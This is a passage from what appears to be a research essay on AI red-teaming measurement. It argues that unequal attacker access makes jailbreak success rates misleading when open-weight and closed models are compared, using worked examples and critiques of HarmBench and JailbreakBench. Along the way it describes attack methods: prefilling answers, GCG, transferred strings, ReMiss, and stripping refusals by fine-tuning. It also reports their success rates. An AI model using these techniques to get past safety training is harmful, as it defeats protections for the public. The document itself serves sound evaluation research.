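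Two automatic judges, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and Qwen3Guard-8B, scored the replies. The main results count an attempt as successful only if both judges found the reply sufficiently harmful. The study reports both the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts worked and the success rate of the single best strategy, with five attempts per request.

Without prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most of them. With all the prefilled openings available, the rate came close to 100% on nearly every model. The lowest rate among the large recent models was 75%, for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four of the other models.

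An access gap is the difference in attack success on one model between two levels of access. DeepSeek-R1's gap couldn't have exceeded 17 points on the first measure, because the model already complied with 83% of requests. A model that refuses nearly everything under ordinary conditions can have a much larger gap. Prefilling can therefore bring models with very different ordinary refusal rates to almost the same score.

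The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of opening. Across six large models, the best strategy had an average success rate of 73.7%, compared with 19.6% for a generic agreeable opening. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, initially seemed to resist the attack. Even the full set of openings succeeded on 25% of requests when the researchers prefilled the model's reasoning, but the rate rose to at least 99% when they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer.

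A model that skips its reasoning is also less capable. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of problems on a mathematics test, and nearly every strategy that skipped the reasoning lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. An opening written specifically for the model obtained harmful answers to 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. The loss of reasoning may not protect anyone when a request mainly calls for factual knowledge, but a success rate alone doesn't show whether the attack has made the model less useful to the attacker.

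Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with changing the weights directly to suppress refusal. The altered models complied with 78.2% of requests for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, 91.6% for its non-reasoning version and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. These rates were roughly the same as those for the unaltered models with all the prefilled openings. An attacker might therefore succeed about as often through a closed model's API that permits prefilling as with access to the weights. The prefilled answers weren't always as good, though. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of successful replies and rated those from the altered models better in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next versions, but it rated the prefilled replies better in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B.

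Two features of the scoring limit how far these figures apply to closed models. The researchers counted harmful text in a model's reasoning as a success even if the final answer was a refusal. That makes sense for a downloaded model, because its user can read everything it writes. But Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5, so an attacker might get nothing from harmful reasoning that ends in a refusal. The researchers also relied on automatic judges and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

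A later test from the same organisation, the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, found an even wider gap with less effort. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests and with up to 99.4% when the researchers prefilled the start of its answer. They used the same short opening for every request, so an attacker wouldn't need to write new ones. The 0.3% fairly describes how Kimi K3.1 Pro treats someone who can only send it prompts, but it can't be used to predict what happens when an attacker controls the first words of the answer.

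### Which models still accept prefilling?

In October 2025, Anthropic still recommended that developers use prefilling to skip introductory remarks or make Claude answer in a fixed format. Prefilling already didn't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

Anthropic has removed prefilling from some Claude models, while others still accept it. According to the release notes, Claude Opus 4.6 launched without it on 5 February 2026, as did Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Programs written for Claude Haiku 4.5 may also break on Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, because requests with a prefilled opening can now return an error.

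The announcements don't include a reason. Anthropic may have wanted to prevent jailbreaks, or the reason may be the older conflict between prefilling and extended thinking, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 always reason before answering. Companies also differ in whether they allow prefilling. In February 2026, the month Opus 4.6 appeared, Struppek and colleagues noted that several providers' APIs supported it.

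### Fine-tuning

OpenAI once let customers fine-tune its models through an API, and an undated announcement from the company says that thousands of organisations had used the API to train hundreds of thousands of models. A customer who uses such an API to remove a model's refusal training needs no jailbreak prompt. Researchers have also used the loss that fine-tuning APIs report as a substitute for token probabilities when optimising prompts.

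OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start. On 2 July, the restriction was extended to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The page doesn't give a reason for the closure.

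During this period, two research groups can have different access to the same model on the same day. A university laboratory that has regularly used a fine-tuned model can still retrain it, but one opening its first account cannot. If only the first group finds a way to remove the refusals, the difference is due to their account histories. Despite the closure, customers can also keep running existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models, so anyone who removed a model's refusals before the deadline may still have a working copy, unless OpenAI finds it and shuts it down.

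### When the interface changes and the weights do not

Withdrawing an API feature can raise a model's measured robustness without changing its weights. Suppose Anthropic had disabled prefilling for Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and changed nothing else. Of the two attacks that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried on the model, only the transferred one would have remained, and the highest measured success rate would have fallen from 100% to 0%. That fall would not have been evidence that the model had become better at refusing, because its refusal training and harmful knowledge would have been the same. People with only API access would have lost a very effective attack, but whether a safety score should credit the provider for that is a separate question.

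Real changes are often harder to interpret than this example because Anthropic withdrew prefilling as it released new models. If an older Claude model has a success rate of 90% with prefilling and a newer one has 10% without it, the newer model may have much better refusal training or may only have a more restrictive API. OpenAI's changes to logit bias and fine-tuning are easier to interpret because they affected models that were already in use. Success rates measured before and after such a change can differ even if the table lists the same model name.

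An interface can also become more informative. In May 2026, Anthropic documented a field that accompanies some refusals and gives a category, such as cyber or bio, and an explanation. Claude Fable 5 runs separate safety classifiers on requests and answers, and the API marks the reply when one of them blocks it. The mark helps researchers distinguish a classifier's block from a refusal the model wrote. Attackers can use the same information to decide what to change. Customers can also have refused requests sent automatically to another model. A researcher who turned this option on and overlooked it could attribute the second model's answer to the first.

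The same model may behave differently on different platforms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, requests that used an older tool for controlling a computer returned an error everywhere except on Amazon's cloud service, where the tool still worked. That tool has little to do with jailbreaks, but the example shows why a model's name doesn't fully specify what a tester could do with it, which can also depend on the date, the platform and the type of account.

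Nobody outside the companies can easily measure how much the interface changes have altered the 2024 results. OpenAI scheduled the versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked for shutdown by 23 October 2026, and Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku in April. The Llama and Gemma models in the same study are open-weight, so anyone who kept a copy can still run the original tests with the same access as in 2024.

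## How can unequal access change a ranking?

When a table compares a gradient attack on an open-weight model with a gradient-free attack on a closed one, the model that is easier to jailbreak can look safer, even if every number is correct.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates how a whole country will vote. They imagine a team that tests two jailbreaks on one system and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. The team probably wants to conclude that the first jailbreak is better, but that goes beyond the observed difference, because it is a claim about requests outside the test and depends on what "better" means. A researcher who tests two models and concludes that one is safer goes beyond the data in the same way.

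The quantity behind the estimate is the attack success probability. To define it, a researcher has to specify what Chouldechova and colleagues call a threat model, which has three parts:

- the success criteria, which determine whether a reply counts as harmful compliance with a request
- the distribution of goals, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the test set represents
- the attack conditions, such as the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

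For a model *m*, success criteria *s*, distribution of goals *D* and attack conditions *C*, the attack success probability is

α(m; s, D, C) = Pr[s(R, q) = 1]

where *q* is a request drawn at random from *D*, and *R* is the model's reply when an attacker working under conditions *C* tries to get an answer to *q*. In an actual test, the judge stands in for *s* and a list of requests stands in for *D*.

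The attack conditions include the system on which the attacker builds the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues call this system L_0 and the target L. L_0 is the same as L in a direct attack but not in a transferred one. Identifying L_0 doesn't fully describe the attacker's access, because L_0 = L even in a query-only attack, where the attacker sees only text. The conditions therefore also have to include what the attacker could read from L_0.

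According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities would support the conclusion if they were known exactly. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately estimates its own probability. Judge errors can undermine measurement validity. In one of the paper's examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Unequal numbers of attempts are another common problem, and *Fair ASR* (2026) lists attack budgets among the reasons why success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

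Unequal access is a problem of conceptual coherence, so a perfect judge and unlimited requests wouldn't solve it. Using the same procedure on both models doesn't always solve it either. Suppose a researcher optimises a string on an open-weight model, then sends it unchanged to that model and to a closed one. The attack is direct for the open-weight model but transferred for the closed one. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the general point with a benchmark whose questions have leaked into one system's training data, so the same test no longer measures the same thing in each system. They add that a valid comparison can require different procedures, such as English and French versions of a test for toxic speech in Canada.

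*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), an earlier version of their argument, concluded that researchers generally should not compare success rates across systems. The later paper sets out conditions under which they can, but excludes attacks through the weights. That exclusion is not entirely clear, because GCG, one of the paper's main examples, needs gradients computed from the weights. The notation, example and bound below are not part of the paper and extend its argument to attackers with different access.

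### A worked example

Let ASR(*m*, *a*) be the attack success rate on model *m* under access *a*, which can be direct, transferred or query-only. The requests, judge and number of attempts stay the same. Transferred and query-only attacks are both black-box, but they are separate values of *a* because their success rates can differ greatly.

Suppose model A is open-weight and model B is closed. The figures below are invented and represent true rates, with no sampling or judging error.

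| Access | Model A (open-weight) | Model B (closed) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80% | 90% | −10 points |
| Transferred | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
| Query-only | 40% | 50% | −10 points |

B is weaker by 10 points in every row, so A should rank as more robust in any comparison with matched access. But only B's developer, or someone with a special arrangement, can observe the 90%. An outside researcher who wants to include GCG will probably run it directly on A and send B a string optimised on another model. If both results go into a column labelled "gradient", the published table looks like this:

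| Model | Gradient | Query-only |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 50% |

Researchers often reduce such a table to one number per model. Here are the results of three ways to do so, where a lower number means a safer-looking model:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two columns | 60% | 40% |
| Leave B's gradient cell blank and average the rest | 60% | 50% |
| Take each model's highest rate | 80% | 50% |

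B looks safer in each case. Leaving the cell blank is less misleading than reporting a transferred result under a "gradient" heading, but it doesn't correct the average. B's average is then just its query-only result, while A's also includes a direct attack that succeeds twice as often as the query-only attack on A.

Taking the highest rate for each model puts A and B in the wrong order because the strongest attack was tried on A but not on B. The order would be correct if researchers had tried direct attacks on both models (80% and 90%) or on neither (40% and 50%). The method may seem the most cautious choice because a real attacker needs only one attack that works.

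Now suppose B's developer publishes the weights and changes nothing else. Researchers can then replace the 30% in the gradient column with 90%, which raises B's average from 40% to 70%. B falls from 20 points ahead of A to 10 points behind it, even though it would respond to any given prompt exactly as it did before.

#### When does the order reverse?

A large benchmark may include many attacks, only some of which use gradients. Suppose that B is weaker than A by *d* points under any matched attack, that its access gap between direct and transferred attacks is *g* points, and that *k* of the benchmark's *n* columns mix the two. The difference between the models' averages is then

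average for A − average for B = (k/n) × g − d

In the example, this is ½ × 60 − 10, or 20 points. B wrongly ranks as safer whenever (*k*/*n*) × *g* is greater than *d*. With one mixed column out of ten, the difference would be 6 − 10 = −4, and A would correctly rank first. With two, it would be 12 − 10 = 2, and B would rank first. Replacing a single query-only attack with a gradient attack could therefore reverse a benchmark's ranking. Real models won't have the same *d* and *g* in every column, but the formula shows why close rankings are the most vulnerable, because even a small share of mixed columns can outweigh a small difference between models.

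Unequal access can also exaggerate the difference between two models while leaving their ranking correct. Suppose direct attacks succeeded on only 60% of requests to B, and transferred attacks on 10%. B would be 20 points safer than A under direct attack, but the gradient column would show a lead of 70 points. The same arithmetic applies to two closed models if only one API permits prefilling.

Some benchmarks avoid mixing white-box and black-box results in the same column. *SoK* reports the two kinds of attack separately, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes a black-box attacker for every system.

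### How much of the gap comes from access?

The gradient column shows a gap of 50 points between A and B. Adding and subtracting B's success rate under direct attack divides the gap into two parts:

ASR(A, direct) − ASR(B, transferred)

= [ASR(A, direct) − ASR(B, direct)] + [ASR(B, direct) − ASR(B, transferred)]

= (80 − 90) + (90 − 30)

= −10 + 60

The model part, −10, compares A and B under the same attack. The access part, +60, is how much more often a direct attack on B succeeds than a transferred one. It is large enough to hide that B is the weaker model.

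An outsider can't calculate either part from the published table, because both depend on ASR(B, direct). This number cancels when the two parts are added, so any value from 0% to 100% is consistent with the 50-point gap. The table below gives four possibilities.

| Success rate of direct attacks on B | Model part | Access part |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | +50 |
| 90% | −10 | +60 |
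| 100% | −20 | +70 |

The published table would look the same whether direct attacks on B succeeded 30% or 80% of the time. At 30%, access made no difference and B is much more robust than A. At 80%, the models are equally robust under direct attack, and access accounts for the whole gap.

A larger test wouldn't help. With 200 requests per model, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 42 to 58 points, so a researcher would call the difference statistically significant. With 20,000 requests, the interval would shrink to about 49 to 51 points, but it would still be centered on the table's 50-point gap, while the difference between the models under direct attack is −10 points. Adding more models wouldn't help either if every open-weight model faced direct attacks and every closed model faced transferred ones, because model type and attack type would still always change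 together.

#### A split that outsiders can measure

There is another way to divide the gap, using A's success rate under transferred attack instead of B's under direct attack:

ASR(A, direct) − ASR(B, transferred)

= [ASR(A, direct) − ASR(A, transferred)] + [ASR(A, transferred) − ASR(B, transferred)]

= (80 − 20) + (20 − 30)

= 60 − 10

The published table omits ASR(A, transferred), but any outsider can measure it by sending A the same strings that were sent to B. The surrogate used to optimise those strings must be a third model, since a string optimised on A would be a direct attack on A.

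This split gives the same two numbers under either type of attack only because the invented figures give both models an access gap of 60 points. If direct attacks again succeeded on 60% of requests to B, but its transferred rate stayed at 30%, B would be more robust than A by 20 points under direct attack and less robust by 10 points under transferred attack. Neither split would be wrong, because which model is more robust would depend on the attacker.

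Testing A with transferred attacks therefore shows how the models compare when the attacker has neither model's weights. To predict from this how they would compare if the attacker had both models' weights, we must also assume that the two access gaps are about equal. The gaps can differ greatly. With prefilling, Struppek and colleagues found a gap of at most 17 points for DeepSeek-R1 in their study of 50 model settings, but up to 99 points for Kimi K3.1 Pro in their later report on that model.

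Even using the same attacks on open and closed models doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. In *SoK*, the same 16 black-box attacks had an average success rate of 26.5% on models available only through an API and 36.8% on models with accessible weights. *SoK* does not attribute this difference to access alone, because the two groups also differed in size, safety training and the policies of the services running them.

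### What can outsiders infer about the missing result?

Outsiders can't calculate how well B would resist an attacker who had its weights, but they can rule out some possibilities. Statisticians call a quantity like this partially identified. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the term to mean that the observed data are compatible with more than one value of the quantity. Statisticians usually report the range of compatible values.

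The safest range makes no assumptions about the missing data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of this range equals the share of outcomes that are missing. If 20% of the people in a survey don't answer a yes-or-no question, the range for the share who would say yes is 20 percentage points wide. For B under full access, every outcome is missing, so the range is an uninformative 0% to 100%.

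#### Deriving the bound

One further assumption makes the range narrower. Let W(m, a) be the worst-case success rate on model *m* under access *a*, meaning the highest rate that any attacker with that access could achieve within a fixed budget. Someone who has the weights can run the model, send it prompts and read the text, ignoring everything else. Full access therefore includes every strategy available to a black-box attacker, and the best option on a longer list can't be worse than the best option on a shorter one. For model B,

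W(B, full) ≥ W(B, black-box) ≥ max(30%, 50%) = 50%

The second inequality is there because researchers may not have found the best black-box attack. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the result is

50% ≤ W(B, full) ≤ 100%

A's measured rate of 80% lies inside B's possible range of 50% to 100%. If 80% is A's worst case, B could be up to 30 points safer or up to 20 points less safe, so the order of the two models is undetermined. The 80% is also only a lower limit, since researchers may later find a better direct attack on A. This widens the possible difference between the models but doesn't settle their order.

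*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a close parallel to this reasoning in economics, the "monotone treatment response" assumption that a more intense treatment never reduces the outcome. If access is the treatment and a successful jailbreak is the outcome, the formula for the limits gives exactly 50% and 100%. The formula works even if nobody has observed the treatment in question, as when an outsider studies a closed model.

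Results for individual requests can narrow the range further. Transferred attacks succeeded on 30% of requests to B and query-only attacks on 50%, but the published averages don't show whether these were the same requests. If query-only attacks succeeded on every request where transferred attacks did, the lower limit remains 50%. If there was no overlap, an attacker who tried both methods would succeed on 80% of requests, provided that the budget allowed for both, and the range would be 80% to 100%. B could then at best tie with A's measured rate.

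Black-box results can raise the lower limit of B's possible full-access success rate, but the upper limit stays at 100% however many attacks fail. If B's best black-box result were 85%, outsiders would know that its full-access rate was higher than the 80% measured on A. But even a very low black-box result couldn't show that B would resist an attacker with the weights better than A. Occasionally the lower limit also reaches 100%. Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on all 50 requests when they prefilled Claude 3 Opus's answers, so access to the weights couldn't have raised the success rate on those requests.

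#### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to the best attacker and can fail for any particular algorithm. On one open-weight model in *SoK*, Qwen3-8B, the best black-box attack succeeded on 97% of requests, while the best attack that needed the weights succeeded on 78%. GCG might likewise succeed on fewer than 50% of requests to B, and an attacker with the weights would then do better to use the query-only method.

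The attack budget also has to be the same at both levels of access and cover the same resources. If the black-box attacker could make 1,000 attempts and the attacker with the weights only ten, the second attacker's wider choice of strategies might not make up for having fewer attempts.

The two attackers may also face different systems, because someone with the weights can leave out the provider's filters. This should only make the attack easier, so the bound still holds. It could fail if something else in the product helps the attacker, as a harmless-looking system prompt did in one of the tests by Park and colleagues. An attacker who has the weights but doesn't know the product's prompt may be unable to reproduce the black-box result.

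Stronger assumptions give more definite answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends adding assumptions one by one and reporting how much each narrows the range of possible answers. The table below does this for B. Each model's access gap is measured from its best black-box result, so A's gap is 80 − 40, or 40 points.

| Assumption | B's worst case under full access | Order against A's 80% |
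|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | Undetermined |
| Fuller access never weakens the best attacker | 50% to 100% | Undetermined |
| In addition, B's access gap is no larger than A's | 50% to 90% | Undetermined |
| In addition, the two access gaps are equal | 90% | B is weaker |

Only the last assumption produces a ranking, and it is the hardest to defend. It gives the right answer here because the example has equal gaps by design. For real models, outsiders would need a reason to expect equal gaps, and the black-box results can't provide one.

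### Is access a confounder?

Access could loosely be called a confounder, which is roughly a third factor that creates a misleading association between two others. In a drug study, for example, age could be a confounder if older patients were both more likely to take the drug and more likely to die. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares several formal definitions and recommends one that applies only to "pre-exposure" variables, which in the drug study are those settled before the patient takes the drug. The variable must also belong to a set that is sufficient to remove the bias, and from which nothing can be left out.

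Whether access fits this definition depends on the question. If a researcher asks whether releasing a model's weights makes the model easier to jailbreak, the release is the exposure, and it gives outsiders access to the weights. Access is then part of how the release has its effect, so it isn't a confounder. Holding access constant would remove much of the effect the researcher wants to measure, just as comparing only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs would remove much of smoking's effect on lifespan.

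If the question is instead whether A's refusal training works better than B's, the exposure is the training, and access isn't a result of it. A developer's plan to release the weights could affect both how it trains the model and what attackers can later do, so the plan could confound the comparison by affecting the score through access. The standard remedy is to compare models within the same level of access. Outsiders can do this for black-box attacks, but they can compare only open-weight models on attacks that use the weights.

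Calling something a confounder can hide a fault in the test itself. Chouldechova and colleagues note that several well-known jailbreak papers recommend standardising possible confounding factors, but they question whether reply length is one. Mazeika and colleagues had found lower success rates with longer replies. But adding text to the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless, so a more plausible explanation is that the judge's error rate changes with length. Access, however, affects whether the model actually complies, so even a perfect judge would find a higher success rate under direct attack.

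#### One column, two measurements

The theory of psychological testing offers a more precise description. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal condition

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where *X* is the score, *ξ* is the underlying trait, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. They call this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between groups, and they apply the idea to benchmarks that compare AI models as well as to tests designed for people. Chouldechova and colleagues have a simple example of what can go wrong: an intelligence test in a language that only some of the children speak.

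The gradient column fails this condition because it in effect lists the results of two different tests. When B's developer published the weights in the earlier example, B moved from the closed group to the open-weight group and its score rose from 30% to 90%, even though its tendency to refuse any given prompt stayed the same.

If direct attacks added exactly 60 points to every open-weight model's score, the gradient column would still rank open-weight models correctly against each other, and closed models against each other. Only comparisons between the two groups would be wrong. In practice, a closed model could appear weak in this column mainly because it resembles the surrogate, so rankings among closed models may be unreliable too.

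Measurement invariance presupposes a single underlying trait, and robustness may not be one. A model could resist transferred strings better than another model but resist direct attacks worse, and no single number would then describe both kinds of resistance. Sühr and colleagues point out that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups. The gradient column is a flawed test for comparing refusal training. But the 80% and the 30% may both be relevant to how easily outsiders can misuse each model as released, because outsiders can run gradient attacks on A but not on B.

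## What access did published comparisons give attackers?

Researchers can't run gradient attacks directly on closed models, so some have left those cells blank in their comparison tables, and others have filled them with results from transferred attacks. Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid this choice by testing only open-weight models or only closed ones. A third tests both kinds, but removes the filters around the open-weight models and leaves those around the closed models in place.

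### How HarmBench treats attacks that can't run

HarmBench covers 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. Mazeika and colleagues tested 24 open-weight and nine closed models, but four of the 33 also accept images and have separate results. The main table gives results for the other 29 models under 16 methods, including a baseline that sends 400 harmful requests without any attack.

Half of the methods in this table have no results for any of the eight closed models. Six of these methods, including GCG, use gradients. The other two are Stochastic Few-Shot, which picks its examples by the probability that the target model assigns to a particular string, and AutoDAN, which starts from hand-written jailbreak prompts and repeatedly alters and recombines them. The eight methods that ran on every model include PAIR, TAP and GCG-Transfer, a version of GCG that optimises its strings on surrogate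 models.

Lack of access doesn't explain every blank, because the six gradient columns are also empty for Qwen 72B and Mixtral 8x7B, two large open-weight models. The reason may be computing time, since GCG took 20 minutes to attack a single request on a model about a tenth the size of Qwen 72B.

#### Averages that skip the blanks

The bottom row of the table averages each column over the models that have a result, so different columns cover different models. GCG's average success rate of 54.3% covers 19 open-weight models, while GCG-Transfer's 38.8% covers all 29 models. On the 19 models with results for both methods, GCG-Transfer averages 45.5%, which is 8.8 percentage points below GCG, compared with 15.5 points in the bottom row.

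Blank table entries can also change which of two attacks ranks higher. AutoDAN has a higher printed average success rate (52.7%) than a version of TAP that reuses prompts developed against GPT-4 (48.3%). But on the 21 open-weight models tested with both, the TAP prompts did slightly better, at about 54% to AutoDAN's 53%. The average row for copyright requests is wrong. It lists a success rate of 50.7% for GCG, although GCG succeeded on no more than 10% of these requests on any model.

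Mazeika and colleagues don't rank open-weight models against closed ones. Their chart of the most robust models includes only open-weight ones, and their main conclusions are that no attack or defence works everywhere and that robustness doesn't depend on size within a model family. They describe their model R2D2 as having the third-lowest average attack success rate "of all models", but this is true only among the open-weight ones. Claude 2, a closed model, averaged about 2% on the attacks that ran on it.

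Others can still easily average the rows of the full table to produce a ranking. The table below shows three such rankings of five models.

| Model | All attacks with a result | The eight attacks that ran on every model | The same eight without GCG-Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (closed) | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2 7B (open-weight) | 8.4% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| R2D2 (open-weight) | 18.9% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
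| Gemini Pro (closed) | 22.5% | 22.5% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.5% |

R2D2 looks more robust than Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo if the averages skip the blank cells, but less robust than both on the eight shared attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 to resist GCG, and none of the six gradient methods succeeded on more than 5.5% of requests, so including them lowers its average attack success rate. This bias is the opposite of the one in the example of models A and B, so blank cells can favour either kind of model.

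Llama 2 7B shows the more familiar bias. It trails Claude 1 by 2.9 points when each average includes every available result, by 1 point on the shared attacks, and by only 0.1 points without GCG-Transfer. Leaving out GCG-Transfer makes sense because Llama 2 7B was one of its four surrogates, along with Llama 2 13B and two Vicuna models, so the results labelled as transfer for these four models come from a direct attack. The transferred version of TAP puts OpenAI's models at a similar disadvantage, since its prompts came from a search against GPT-4. Those prompts succeeded on 58.5% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 36.4% for ordinary TAP.

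Even the results from attacks run on both open and closed models don't isolate the effect of refusal training. Mazeika and colleagues couldn't remove the filters in Anthropic's and Google's APIs, and they warn that they therefore couldn't directly measure the robustness of the Claude and Gemini models themselves. Claude 1 tied with Llama 2 7B, but it was tested with filters and Llama 2 7B was not. As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI's API had no such filters.

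The choice of models also affects the comparison. Several of the open-weight models, such as Mistral 7B and SOLAR, had no specific safety training. With no attack, the open-weight models complied with about 30% of requests on average and the closed models with about 14%, so much of the difference between the two groups existed before anyone used gradients.

#### A reversal in the image results

The ranking of the four models that accept images reverses in the expected direction. Two of the methods use gradients to alter an image until the model complies, so they couldn't run on GPT-4V, the only closed model of the four. Two others ran on all four models. One writes the harmful request onto the image, and the other sends the original request and image unaltered.

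Averaged over the available results, attacks succeeded on 18% of requests to GPT-4V and 31% of requests to the open-weight model InstructBLIP. The InstructBLIP average includes gradient-based attacks that GPT-4V did not face. On the two methods used against both models, GPT-4V's rate is still 18% but InstructBLIP's falls to 12%, which makes the closed model look less safe. InstructBLIP may just be bad at following instructions written on an image, which would lower the attacks' success rate for a reason unrelated to safety. But including attacks that only one model faced doesn't fix that problem with the shared methods.

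### Filling the gap with transferred strings

HarmBench has separate columns for direct and transferred GCG attacks, but *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports both in one row. The JailbreakBench researchers tested two open-weight and two closed models on 100 harmful requests. They ran GCG directly on the open-weight models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, they used strings they had optimised on Vicuna.

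| Attack | Access the attack uses | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Text replies | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | Weights for Vicuna and Llama-2; transfer for the GPT models | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Popular hand-written template | Text replies | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt template with random search | Token probabilities | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

The paper explains in its text where the GCG strings came from, but its results table lacks the access column added here. A reader who sees only the published table could conclude that GCG is twenty times as effective on Vicuna as on GPT-4, when part of that difference is effectiveness lost in transfer. The table does leave GCG's query counts blank for the GPT models, because the researchers thought it unclear how to count a transferred attack's queries.

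In this case, the mixed row doesn't change the ranking. Averaged over all four attacks, the attack success rate is 23% against Llama-2, 29% against GPT-4, 53% against GPT-3.5 and 82% against Vicuna. Without GCG, the figures are 30%, 37%, 55% and 83%. The two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, have the lowest and highest rates, so a conclusion about open-weight models in general would depend on which of them the researchers included.

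Ranking the models by their highest rate gives a different order, with GPT-4 first at 78%, Vicuna and Llama-2 tied at 90%, and GPT-3.5 last at 93%. All four rates come from attacks that don't use gradients, so GPT-4's lead isn't due to the lack of a direct gradient attack on it. The lead may not hold against an attacker who has the weights, though. As in the example of models A and B, the measured rate is only a lower bound, so GPT-4's worst case under full access could be anything from 78% to 100%.

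Results can also vary widely when access stays the same. GCG succeeded on 3% of Chao and colleagues' requests to Llama-2, but Mazeika and colleagues ran it directly on the same model and succeeded on 32.5% of theirs. Chao and colleagues note that their GCG results are lower than earlier ones and suggest that the main reasons are harder requests and a stricter judge. A ranking that took Llama-2's score from one benchmark and GPT-4's from the other could therefore be wrong even if both attacks had used the weights.

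In the same paper, the researchers explain the limits of transferred attacks when they discuss defences. They optimised strings on an undefended model and sent them to the same model behind various filters. A filter for improbable text cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3%. They warn that such a test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, since an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it. The 4% success rate on GPT-4 is also only a lower bound, because nobody adapted those strings to GPT-4.

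Chao and colleagues conclude that even recent closed models are highly vulnerable without extra defences. The 78% success rate on GPT-4 is enough to support this conclusion without a comparison with open-weight models. The JailbreakBench website lists open and closed models on separate leaderboards. The benchmark's rules forbid attackers to change the system prompt or prefill the answer. These restrictions equalise access on two points where APIs differ, but they give attackers of Vicuna and Llama-2 less freedom than real users of those models have.

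### The same mixture without gradients

Attacks that need no gradients can produce mixed results too. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presented ReMiss, an attack for a grey-box setting. The attacker needs the target's log-probabilities for chosen answers and full access to a second model, called the reference. The reference is ideally the model that the developer fine-tuned to make the target.

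ReMiss compares the two models to estimate how strongly safety training has pushed the target away from a harmful answer. If *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* a harmless answer and *y⁻* a harmful one, the attack calculates

ReGap(x) = log [P(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x)]

where *P* is the target's probability and *P_ref* is the reference model's. Suppose the reference finds both answers equally likely, and the target finds the harmless one 20 times as likely as the harmful one. ReGap is then ln 20, or about 3. The attack looks for readable text that lowers this number when added to the request, ideally to below zero. It then uses the best examples to train a language model that can write such text for new requests within seconds.

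The attacker's access changes during a ReMiss attack. The attacker reads the target's probabilities while collecting examples, but only sends finished prompts in the final test, where Xie and colleagues describe the target as completely black-box. A benchmark that recorded only final-test access would put ReMiss in the same category as PAIR, which doesn't use probabilities at any stage.

With ten attempts per request, ReMiss succeeded on 94.2% of new requests to Vicuna-13B, 98.1% to Vicuna-7B, 100% to Mistral-7B and 10.6% to Llama-2-7B. Each rate was higher than GCG's on the same model, even though GCG had access to gradients. Xie and colleagues also tested the closed model GPT-4o by reusing attacks developed on open-weight models, and report that the attacks transferred well.

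These results suit the paper's purpose of comparing attacks. They would not support a ranking of GPT-4o against Vicuna, because the attacker tuned ReMiss with Vicuna's own probabilities but had no such information about GPT-4o. Replacing "white-box" with "grey-box" in the column heading would not help, because only the results for the open-weight models are grey-box.

### Testing only one kind of model

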